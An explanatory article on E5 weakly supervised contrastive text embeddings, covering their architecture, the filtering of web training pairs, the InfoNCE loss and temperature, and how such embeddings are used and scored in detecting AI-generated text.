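# Weakly supervised contrastive text embeddings (E5 and its relatives) and their use in detecting AI-generated text

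## Text embeddings and the detection of machine-written text

A text embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a model computes for a whole text. Texts with related meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a program can compare meanings by arithmetic. In *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the uses of embeddings into similarity (spotting duplicates, sorting documents into clusters), relevance (finding the passage that answers a question) and encoding (supplying the numbers to another program, such as a classifier).

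E5 is a family of English embedding models that Microsoft researchers released in December 2022 and described in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang et al., 2022). They trained the models on pairs of related texts from the web and offered them for search, clustering and classification. They did not mention AI-generated text, but other researchers have since tried using E5 vectors to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text.

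### From tokens to one vector

E5 is a Transformer encoder, a neural network that processes all the words of a text together. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, an encoder from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token starts with a vector that encodes its identity and its position. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from the tokens on both sides of it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The smaller BERT has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million adjustable weights; the larger has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million weights. E5-base and E5-large start from versions of these two networks, and E5-small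 starts from a more compact one, MiniLM.

The E5 encoder outputs one vector per token. E5 combines these into a single vector by average pooling, which adds the token vectors and divides the sum by the number of tokens. For example, if vectors had two coordinates instead of 768, a text whose two tokens have the vectors (1, 5) and (5, 3) would get the vector (3, 4).

Cosine similarity then compares two texts by the angle between their vectors:

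cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

If a second text has the vector (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For a third text at (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity with the first text is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it.

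Averaging loses information. Two tokens that are both at (3, 4) have the same average as the pair above, though the tokens differ. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this matters, using all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 Wikipedia texts. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors. Raw BERT averaged 0.396 and E5-base only 0.029. In encoders like E5, the token vectors of one text bunch together, so their average represents them well. The score covers only the averaging step, so a low score doesn't show whether earlier layers have already dropped some feature of the writing.

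### Why raw BERT vectors match texts poorly

BERT is a masked language model, which means it is trained to fill in hidden words. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model is trained to predict the original tokens from the surrounding text. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with no human labelling. They also trained the model to predict whether one sentence actually followed another.

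Neither exercise measures how similar two texts are in meaning. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) attributed part of the problem to the fact that training multiplies the vector of a context by the vectors of candidate words but never by the vector of another context, so nothing directly determines how similar two contexts should be. They also noted that BERT's vectors crowd into a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts look alike, and that the vectors of rare words lie farther from the origin than those of common words, so similarity partly reflects how common the words are.

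Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, showed that averaged BERT vectors capture sentence similarity poorly without further training. They used seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and correlated the ratings with the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors (100 would be perfect agreement). Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, lower than the 61.32 for averaged GloVe vectors, an older and much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Training BERT further on labelled sentence pairs raised its score to 74.89.

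A few coordinates cause much of the unevenness in embedding spaces. When Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, removed just five from each BERT-type model they studied, the remaining space was fairly even in every layer. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined nineteen encoders. The best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with the reference labels by an average of only 0.001 in the ten encoders with evenly spread vectors, compared with 0.055 in the nine with unevenly spread vectors. Training on text pairs usually produces evenly spread vectors, but E5-mistral, a much larger successor to E5, was an exception.

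Reimers and Gurevych also report a result that is directly relevant to detection. They tested a simple classifier on the same averaged BERT vectors that had failed at similarity, using seven tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. The vectors scored 84.94% on average, ahead of GloVe's 81.52%. Cosine similarity treats all coordinates equally, while a classifier can give a few of them large weights and ignore the rest. A vector can therefore hold information that barely affects its distances to other vectors.

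### The detection task

*A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines detection as a yes-or-no classification in which the detector outputs 1 if a language model generated the text and 0 if a person wrote it. A harder task is to identify the generator. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 laboratories. When prompted to name the source, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No model they tested did better than 35% on texts from the other eight laboratories.

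In either variant the detector has nothing but the finished text, and this sets a limit. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the formula. If human and machine texts are equally common, the best possible detector has an average error of

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.8, even a perfect method errs on 10% of texts. Nobody can measure TV for real writing, and Schnell stresses that there is no single distribution of human prose to measure. A schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently, and the generators keep changing too.

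Yes-or-no labels also don't show when a text is partly human and partly machine-made. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose (the words), and either can come from a person or a machine. For example, a person may retell a machine's plot in their own words, or a machine may polish a person's draft.

### The main kinds of detector

One family of detectors runs a text through a language model and records the probability the model assigns to each token. Perplexity summarises these probabilities and is low when the words are predictable. Generated text tends to score low, since generators favour probable words. DetectGPT, a 2023 method, makes slightly reworded copies of a text and checks how far their probability falls below the original's, because generated text tends to sit near a local peak in probability. Binoculars divides a text's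 perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under another model, which corrects for prompts that lead to unusual wording. According to Wu and colleagues, it catches over 90% of ChatGPT samples while flagging 0.01% of human texts. These methods need no labelled examples, but they can wrongly flag people who write predictably. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors, several of them reliant on perplexity, wrongly flagged on average 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. When the experimenters had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

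Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from machine text using labeled examples of both. Some use hand-picked features such as sentence length and punctuation. For years, the standard approach was to fine-tune RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Wu and colleagues report that such models are about 95% accurate on text similar to their training data, but less accurate on unfamiliar domains and generators.

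Two other methods fit neither family. Watermarking plants a hidden pattern in the text, usually during generation, so it works only on text that someone has marked beforehand. The other method is to ask a chatbot whether a text is machine-written. This used to work badly; in one 2023 test, GPT-4 labelled about 95% of human texts as machine-made. More recently, Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon catches 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the commercial classifier Pangram 4.1, with almost no false alarms. A detector built on a 2022 embedding model therefore needs some advantage over these tools to be worth using. One advantage is speed. Reimers and Gurevych processed about 2,000 sentences a second on one graphics card with a model the size of E5-base.

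Most embedding-based detectors are classifiers trained on embedding vectors instead of hand-picked features. Detectors can use the embedding model in three ways, each of which tests something different.

- **Distances alone.** The detector compares a new text's vector with those of known human and machine texts and picks the nearer group. This works only if authorship is a large part of what separates the vectors.
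- **A classifier on fixed vectors.** The encoder stays unchanged. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For E5-base, training sets 768 weights and the threshold. If this works on new texts, the vectors already contained the signal, however faintly it showed in the distances.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on labelled texts changes the encoder's own weights, all 110 million in E5-base, so the vectors themselves change. Reimers and Gurevych thought this the more suitable method for new tasks. It is weaker evidence about E5 as released, because fine-tuning can create a signal that the original vectors lacked.

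### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Recall is the share of machine texts that it catches, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and F1 combines those two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Schnell's imaginary detector shows how far these can diverge. It catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Here it is on two collections of 10,000 essays:

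| | 1% machine-written | 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine essays flagged | 95 of 100 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
| Human essays flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 16% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the first, humans wrote five out of six flagged texts, and a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99%. Research datasets often hold roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts, which makes precision and F1 higher than they would be where machine text is rare.

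Unlike these figures, AUC does not depend on the detector's threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but a high AUC does not guarantee a low false positive rate at any practical threshold.

To measure false positives, researchers need texts that are certainly human, so they usually use ones written before AI writing tools were available. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely flagged essays submitted before ChatGPT's release as AI. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold. The choice of detector matters at least as much as these settings. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated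 web content* (2026), an openly available detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while Pangram 4 flagged only 2.

Good scores also mean little unless the detector is tested out of domain, on topics, generators or kinds of writing absent from its training data. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2 output, is nearly perfect on GPT-2 text, but Wu and colleagues report that its AUC is about 0.75 on text from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

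### The puzzle

Wang and colleagues trained E5 to give similar vectors to a question and its answer, and to a title and its article. A person and a language model can both answer a question correctly and say much the same thing. If E5 kept only meaning, their answers would get the same vector, and no classifier using the vectors could do better than chance. An embedding also cannot add evidence that the text lacked; as Schnell notes, a cruder score can lose separation but cannot create it. So when a detector built on fixed E5 vectors succeeds, either the people and machines in the test wrote about different things, or the vectors retain traces of wording that E5's training did not obviously require.

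## How E5's training pairs were collected and filtered

E5's first training stage gives the two texts of a pair similar vectors, so the choice of pairs largely determines which features of a text those vectors record. Matching texts by hand is slow, and MS MARCO, a widely used collection of web searches with hand-labelled passages, has only about 500,000 training examples (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, *Promptagator*, 2022). Wang and colleagues used about 270 million pairs that already existed on the web, such as questions with their answers and titles with their articles. The supervision is weak because nobody checks the individual pairs. A comment under a Reddit post usually concerns the post, but it may be a joke, a thank-you or part of a quarrel with another commenter.

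### Pairs cut from single documents

The easiest way to get pairs is to cut up one document. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) introduced the inverse cloze task, in which the model is given a sentence and must pick out its context from a batch of candidates. In an ordinary cloze test, it would be given the context and have to fill in the missing text. The paper's example is a sentence from a passage about zebras: "they" are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators. The sentence never mentions zebras, so matching words is not enough to find the right passage. Lee and colleagues removed the sentence from its context in 90% of the examples. They left it in the other 10% so that the model would also learn to match words, which is useful in search.

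Contriever, a search model from *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021), learned from random crops of text. A program picks two spans independently from a 256-token piece of text, each covering between 5% and 50% of it, then deletes a tenth of the tokens at random. The two spans can overlap, which encourages the model to match words.

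Izacard and colleagues compared the two methods on datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Cropping, without the deletions, averaged 32.2 and the inverse cloze task 25.9. The gap was widest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions and cropping scored 75.4 against 27.6. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, the inverse cloze task did slightly better, at 19.4 against 17.7. They suggest that cropping makes training more stable because both spans are the same kind of text. That may also explain the Quora result, since a question and its duplicate are the same kind of text.

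Either method can produce as many pairs as needed, but both halves of a pair come from one document and usually from one author, so no pair matches one person's question with another person's answer. Wang and colleagues considered pairs made this way poor in quality, so they looked for pairs that people had already created by replying, answering and citing.

### Pairs found on the web

They named their collection CCPairs, for "Colossal Clean text Pairs". The first text of each pair is the query and the second is the passage, whatever its length. Here is an example from each main source, with the number of pairs that remained after all the filtering:

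| Source | Query | Passage | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Title: "Constructive Dual DP for Reservoir Optimization" | Abstract, on dynamic programming as a technique for managing reservoirs | 90 million |
| Web pages | Title: "Central Intake Unit Broome County" | Passage on how caseworkers assess a household | 69 million |
| Reddit | Post asking what makes a client good | Upvoted comment: "Respectful of schedules. And pays on time" | 60 million |
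| Wikipedia | Entity and section title: "Lexden History" | Passage on the Iron Age fortifications that crossed the site | 24 million |
| Stack Exchange | Question on whether stopping Python will cause problems for Apache | Upvoted answer: the two are unrelated unless the application uses Python | 19 million |
| News | Headline on a quarterly loss at LG Display | Opening of the Reuters report | 3 million |
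| Others | Mixed, including WikiHow and Yahoo Answers | Mixed | 6 million |

The scientific papers come from the S2ORC collection and also supply citation pairs. When one paper cites another, their titles or their abstracts are paired. For instance, the E5 paper cites *Promptagator*, so their titles would form a pair. Neither text in such a pair is obviously the query, so Wang and colleagues assigned the roles at random.

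Pairs from scientific papers make up a third of the collection. Wang and colleagues gave these pairs a weight of 0.3 in training to keep the model from fitting scientific writing too closely. If the weight scales how often these pairs are sampled, their share falls to about 13%.

The Reddit data run from 2018 to August 2022, and most of the web pages come from an August 2022 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the pairs probably contain very little of the chatbot prose that detectors now look for, though they may include text from earlier generators.

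Wang and colleagues first filtered the pairs with simple rules. They removed Reddit comments that were longer than 4,096 characters or had a score below 1. For the web pages, they used an existing program that identifies the language, removes duplicates and drops passages with high perplexity (improbable wording). The perplexity filter removes garbled text and probably some unusual human writing. They also removed any pair that exactly matched an entry in their test datasets. About 1.3 billion pairs remained, most of them from Reddit and Common Crawl.

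### The consistency filter

The next step removed almost four-fifths of those pairs:

1. Train an embedding model on all 1.3 billion pairs, good and bad.
2. For each pair, use that model to compare the query with its own passage and with 1 million random passages.
3. Rank the passages by similarity to the query. Keep the pair if its own passage comes first or second, and discard it otherwise.

In other words, a pair survives if

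1 + (number of random passages more similar to the query than its own passage) ≤ 2

so at most one passage in the random million may beat the true one. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 2 after inspecting the data by hand. About 270 million pairs passed.

The test favours pairs whose texts are specifically related. The comment about respecting schedules and paying on time suits few posts other than one about good clients. A comment such as "Thanks, great post" would suit thousands, and many random passages would probably fit the query better. If the rankings were random, each pair would have about 2 chances in a million of passing, and only about 2,600 of the 1.3 billion would remain. Reddit and Common Crawl had supplied more than half of the 1.3 billion pairs, but only 129 million of theirs, fewer than one in five, remained after filtering.

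Wang and colleagues took the idea for their filter from *Promptagator*, in which Dai and colleagues had a language model write search queries for documents and trained a search model on the results. They then used that search model to discard every query for which it did not rank the query's own document first. Earlier filters of this kind had relied on a separate model trained on human-labelled data. Dai and colleagues read the discarded pairs and found that most had a query that was so general it matched many documents, or that included invented details. The filter had also removed some good pairs because the search model ranked another document higher.

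In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) applied the same top-2-in-a-million test to 470 million pairs from public datasets and kept about 235 million. They also tried keeping every pair above a fixed cosine similarity, but this discarded good pairs with low similarity and led to worse search results. Ranking avoids this because it compares a passage only with other candidates for the same query, so no single threshold has to suit both Reddit comments and scientific abstracts.

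### Why a model can filter its own training data

Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on data that includes bad pairs can still be used to identify them, because neural networks fit the correct examples in a noisy dataset before they memorise the wrong ones.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They trained an image classifier with 40% of the labels changed at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it reproduced the wrong labels. They proved that a simple linear classifier behaves the same way. At first, all examples affect the classifier's weights about equally, so the correctly labelled majority determines the overall direction of the updates. As the classifier fits those examples, their influence shrinks, and the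 mislabelled examples begin to dominate.

The argument for E5 is that relevance is a pattern shared by millions of pairs, while mismatched pairs have no common pattern, so a model can only memorise them one by one. *Mitigating Noisy Correspondence by Geometrical Structure Consistency Learning* (2024) uses the same effect to detect mismatched images and captions during contrastive training, a setting closer to E5's than training on image labels.

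There are two reasons for caution. First, real mistakes are less random than the ones Liu and colleagues introduced. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that networks memorise human labelling errors more easily than artificial ones, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. Web pairs can also go wrong in regular ways, as when the same catchphrase appears under thousands of Reddit posts. The ranking step should help with that example, since the million random passages would include many copies of the catchphrase. Second, as Nussbaum and colleagues point out, Wang and colleagues did not publish the details of the filter model or its training, so outsiders cannot check whether training ended before memorisation began.

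### How much the filter helped

Wang and colleagues trained base-size models with and without the filter and averaged their nDCG@10 over six search datasets:

| Training pairs | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| All available | 50.0 | 51.6 |

The first row compares equal numbers of pairs, so the 5.8-point gain from filtering reflects the quality of the pairs. In the second row, the unfiltered set is about four times larger but still scores 1.6 points lower. Much of the harm from bad pairs evidently disappears when there are enough good ones, and the filter's main benefit is then that training takes less compute. With all pairs, filtering helped most on Natural Questions, where the score rose from 35.4 to 39.0, while Quora stayed at 85.7.

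Filtering has also had mixed results elsewhere. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average by 2.5 points and helped on eight of eleven datasets, but it hurt on some of the smallest. *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) repeated the method with newer language models and no filter, and its best results were competitive with the original's filtered results. Filtering seems to matter less when the pairs start out cleaner.

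After training on CCPairs alone, E5-base averaged 42.9 over 15 BEIR datasets, compared with 36.0 for Contriever, which was trained on pairs cut from single documents. Both models start from the smaller BERT, but they differ in batch size and other training settings, so the pairs may not account for the whole gap. BM25, a much older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, averaged 41.7. According to Wang and colleagues, no earlier model trained without labelled data had beaten BM25 on this benchmark. BM25 still did much better than E5-base on some datasets, scoring 36.7 against 16.9 on Touché-2020, which has long documents about controversial topics.

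### What the filter may have removed

The filter discards some good pairs because its model misses the link between the two texts. Nussbaum and colleagues found that a model with 22 million weights regularly discarded true pairs with few words in common, so they switched to one with 109 million. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that, for image classifiers, selecting the examples a network fits early favours easy ones, which may be too narrow a set to learn from well.

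Other pairs are related without being similar. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) studies questions that require several passages to answer. Training a network on passages needed for the same question raised the share of needed passages it found by about nine percentage points, while training the same network on the 50,000 most similar pairs of passages lowered it by 2.1 points. A consistency filter, however, selects for similarity. *MOSAIC* (2025), which uses a filter of the same type, describes the surviving pairs as having "strong semantic alignment" as measured by the embedding model.

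The filter therefore probably removed many pairs that were linked by something other than topic, though nobody has shown this for E5. Web pages are the clearest case, because Wang and colleagues examined pairs of passages from the same page as well as titles. Two passages from one blog may share an author, a tone and punctuation habits while discussing different subjects. The filter would keep such a pair only if one passage was closer to the other than all but one of a million random passages. Shared style would rarely be enough, since many of the random passages would have a similar style and some would match the topic better.

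The inference is hard for outsiders to test because Wang and colleagues did not release their training data and their ablation measured only search. It is also limited because the filter does not penalise shared style. A pair that matches in both subject and style stays in the collection, and the shared style may even have helped it rank in the top two.

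## The contrastive loss and the two stages of training

Wang and colleagues trained E5 in two stages: contrastive pre-training on the 270 million filtered web pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on three much smaller datasets with human labels. Both stages use InfoNCE, a loss (a number that training tries to make small) that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) applied to speech, images, text and game-playing agents in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. InfoNCE trains the model to pick, from the passages in a batch, the one that belongs with a given query.

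### The loss, term by term

For pair number i in a batch of n pairs, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(qᵢ, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, pⱼ)) ]

where the score s is

s(q, p) = cos(E_q, E_p) / τ

- qᵢ and pᵢ are the query and the passage of the pair. The sum runs over all n passages in the batch, including pᵢ.
- E_q and E_p are the embeddings of the two texts. The same encoder computes both, by average pooling.
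- τ (tau) is the temperature, which is 0.01 in both stages.
- log is the natural logarithm, and exp(x) is e to the power x.

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the average loss over the batch.

The other n − 1 passages are the in-batch negatives. They require no extra encoding, because the encoder already processes them as partners of their own queries. E5's batches hold 32,768 pairs, so at each step the encoder processes 65,536 texts and the program computes over a billion cosines between queries and passages. Nobody checks that the negatives are wrong answers, so if two pairs in a batch concern the same question, the loss counts each pair's good answer as a wrong answer for the other.

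Every text also starts with a prefix, "query:" or "passage:". Without it, a text would get the same vector in both roles, and a search for a question might return a reworded version of that question, if the collection contains one, instead of an answer. The prefix lets the encoder place a question near its answers when it is a query and elsewhere when it is a passage. To find duplicate questions, Wang and colleagues put "query:" before both questions.

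Hugging Face's *E5-large* page recommends the "query:" prefix when the vectors feed a classifier, as they do in most E5-based detectors. It also states that the model cuts off texts after 512 tokens. Training used shorter texts, with a limit of 128 tokens in pre-training and 192 in fine-tuning, so a 500-token essay is longer than any text E5 was trained on.

### Temperature, pull and push

Suppose a batch has only three passages, and their cosines with the query are 0.85 for the true partner and 0.80 and 0.75 for the negatives. At a temperature of 0.01 the scores are 85, 80 and 75. Relative to the true partner, the negatives have weights of e⁻⁵ = 0.0067 and e⁻¹⁰ = 0.00005, so the true partner's probability is 1/1.0068 = 0.993. At a temperature of 0.1 the scores are only 8.5, 8.0 and 7.5, and the same cosines give a much less decisive result:

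| Passage | Cosine | Probability at τ = 0.01 | Probability at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True partner | 0.85 | 0.993 | 0.507 |
| Nearer negative | 0.80 | 0.007 | 0.307 |
| Farther negative | 0.75 | 0.00005 | 0.186 |
| Loss | | 0.007 | 0.68 |

To see how training responds, one can work out how the loss changes when each cosine changes slightly. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, give the answer:

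- for the true partner, −(1/τ) × (sum of the negatives' probabilities)
- for each negative, (1/τ) × (that negative's probability)

Training moves against these slopes, so it raises the true partner's cosine (the pull) and lowers the negatives' cosines (the push). The pull exactly equals the total push. In the example, the nearer negative receives 99.3% of the push at a temperature of 0.01 but only 62% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that most resemble correct matches.

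In experiments on images, Wang and Liu found that this concentration is useful up to a point. The models learned worse features when all negatives got the same push, and learned nothing useful when only the nearest negative counted. Even when training works, a very low temperature does some harm, because the nearest "wrong" image often shows the same kind of object, and pushing the two apart damages a useful grouping. E5 faces the same problem when a passage treated as a negative would in fact have answered the query.

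The available evidence favours low temperatures for text search. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) compares 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and finds that search results get much worse when the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.4. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work by Dinu and colleagues in which a higher temperature hurt search and made the vectors vary in fewer independent ways. The Vietnamese experiment can't show whether E5's temperature of 0.01 is too low, because it tested nothing below 0.1.

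### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe what the pull and push produce overall. Alignment means that the two members of a pair get nearby vectors. Uniformity means that the vectors of all texts spread evenly over the possible directions. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

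−(1/τ) × A + U

where

A = average cosine between the members of a true pair

U = average over texts x of log [ average over random texts y of exp(cos(x, y)/τ) ]

Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity, where possible, minimises the second. Both are necessary. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would be perfectly aligned but useless, and U penalises that solution. Wang and Isola also trained models directly on simple measures of the two properties, without InfoNCE, and got results as good or better.

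The theorem applies only loosely to E5. It assumes that both members of a pair come from the same distribution, as two crops of one photograph do, but titles and abstracts are different kinds of text. Perfect uniformity would also give unrelated texts an average cosine of about 0, and E5's average is far from 0.

### Why E5's cosines lie between 0.7 and 1

According to Hugging Face, E5's cosines usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and the cause is the low temperature. The formula shows how this can happen. Only differences between cosines affect the loss, so cosines of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 in the example would have given exactly the same probabilities as 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. At a temperature of 0.01, small differences are also enough. If all 32,767 negatives are equally similar to the query, the true partner reaches a probability of 0.99 once its lead is

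0.01 × log(32,767 × 99) ≈ 0.15

At a temperature of 0.1, the lead would have to be 1.5, three-quarters of the range of cosine similarity from −1 to 1, so the vectors would have to spread out. At 0.01, the model can match almost every pair correctly with similarities inside a band 0.3 wide, and after that the loss does little to spread the vectors further.

This explains why the band can be narrow but not why it is high. A likely reason is that E5 started from BERT, whose vectors were already crowded. Parupudi measured an average cosine between random texts of 0.549 for BERT-base and 0.696 for E5-large, compared with 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, another model trained on text pairs. E5-large's higher average suggests that the starting point isn't the whole explanation, though the comparison with BERT-base is imperfect because the models differ in size. Temperature alone can't explain the high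 band either, since a lower temperature spread the vectors out more evenly in Wang and Liu's image models.

The high average is only a limited defect. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between random texts equals the squared length of the average vector. About 70% of the squared length of an E5-large vector is therefore a component that all texts share, and the other 30% distinguishes one text from another. That 30% is fairly well spread across dimensions. By Parupudi's measure, it uses the equivalent of about 120 of the 1,024 dimensions, compared with about 50 of 768 for BERT-base. The shared component doesn't hurt a linear classifier, because it adds the same amount to every text's score and so only shifts the threshold.

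However, it is a mistake to read the cosines as percentages of similarity. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared the cosines of six encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for 1,379 sentence pairs. With the base model of E5-v2, a 2023 update, 82.6% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, but people had rated only 24.5% of them that similar. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of about 0.2. The model still ranked the pairs well, and its rank correlation with the human ratings, 0.864, was the highest of the six. Tacheny then used other pairs to fit an increasing function that converts cosines to human ratings. Among pairs scoring at least 0.8, the share that people had also rated at least 0.8 rose from 29.6% to between 83% and 86%, while the order of the pairs stayed the same. A detector that compares E5 distances likewise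 needs a threshold fitted to E5, because the same threshold would correspond to a different degree of similarity in another model.

### The ideal score

If an encoder could represent any score at all, what score would InfoNCE teach it? The case of two passages is enough to see the answer. Let A and B be passages, one of which is the true partner of query q while the other is a random draw from the collection. Write P(A) for how often A occurs overall and P(A|q) for how often it occurs as a partner of q. If A is the partner, the probability of drawing these two passages is P(A|q) × P(B). If B is the partner, it is P(A) × P(B|q). When neither case is more likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

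P(A is the partner) = P(A|q) P(B) / [ P(A|q) P(B) + P(A) P(B|q) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(A) P(B) turns this into

r(A) / [ r(A) + r(B) ], where r(p) = P(p|q) / P(p)

This has the same form as the fraction in InfoNCE, with r in place of exp(s). The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so the ideal score is

s(q, p) = log [ P(p|q) / P(p) ] + c = log [ P(q, p) / (P(q) P(p)) ] + c

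The ideal score is the log of how many times more likely the two texts are to occur together than if they were independent, plus a constant. The constant can differ between queries, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change their order or the loss. Van den Oord and colleagues derived this for any number of passages, and the ideal score doesn't depend on the number of negatives.

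Suppose a passage makes up one in a million of the passages in the collection but one in a hundred of those paired with a certain query. The ratio is 10,000, and its natural log is 9.2. At E5's temperature of 0.01, the passage's cosine with the query should be 0.092 higher than that of a passage that is equally common with or without the query. A generic comment such as "Thanks, great post" has a ratio near 1 under almost any post.

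Any feature that makes a pairing more likely raises the ideal score, whether it is topic, genre or, in principle, style, because the formula has no separate term for meaning. Van den Oord and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to match a stretch of recorded speech with what came next. A linear classifier on the model's vectors could identify the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy, although the model had not been trained to recognise voices. A speaker's voice stays the same throughout a recording, so it helps with the matching. E5's vectors can only approximate the ideal score, because they represent each text with a few hundred numbers.

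The average of the log ratio over true pairs is the mutual information between queries and passages, a measure of how much one text reveals about the other. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that

mutual information ≥ log N − average loss

where N is the number of passages to choose from. They presented training as a way of maximising mutual information, but this account has not held up well. Even with a loss of zero, a batch of 32,768 can only establish that the two texts share at least 15 bits (the base-2 log of 32,768), however much they really share. Wang and Isola point out that tighter bounds have often produced worse representations. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator at all. They modified it to estimate mutual information accurately, and the learned representations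 were no more useful than before. They attribute the success of contrastive training to the ratios themselves.

### The training run and the number of negatives

Wang and colleagues pre-trained each model for 20,000 steps of 32,768 pairs each. That is about 655 million pairs, or roughly two and a half passes over the data. Pre-training took one day on 32 V100 graphics cards for E5-base and two days on 64 for E5-large.

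They tested the choice of negatives on base-size models, using the average nDCG@10 (search quality, from 0 to 100) over six search datasets:

| Negatives | Approximate number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same batch | 1,000 | 45.8 |
| Same batch | 8,000 | 50.2 |
| Same batch | 32,000 | 51.6 |
| Same batch plus earlier batches | 64,000 | 43.3 |
| MoCo | 130,000 | 45.5 |

Larger batches improved the scores, though each increase helped less than the one before. The score rose from 30.4 to 40.0 on FiQA, a set of financial questions, but only from 84.0 to 85.7 on duplicate questions from Quora. The comparison may overstate the value of negatives, because a larger batch also contains more true pairs, and Wang and colleagues don't report giving the smaller batches extra training steps to compensate.

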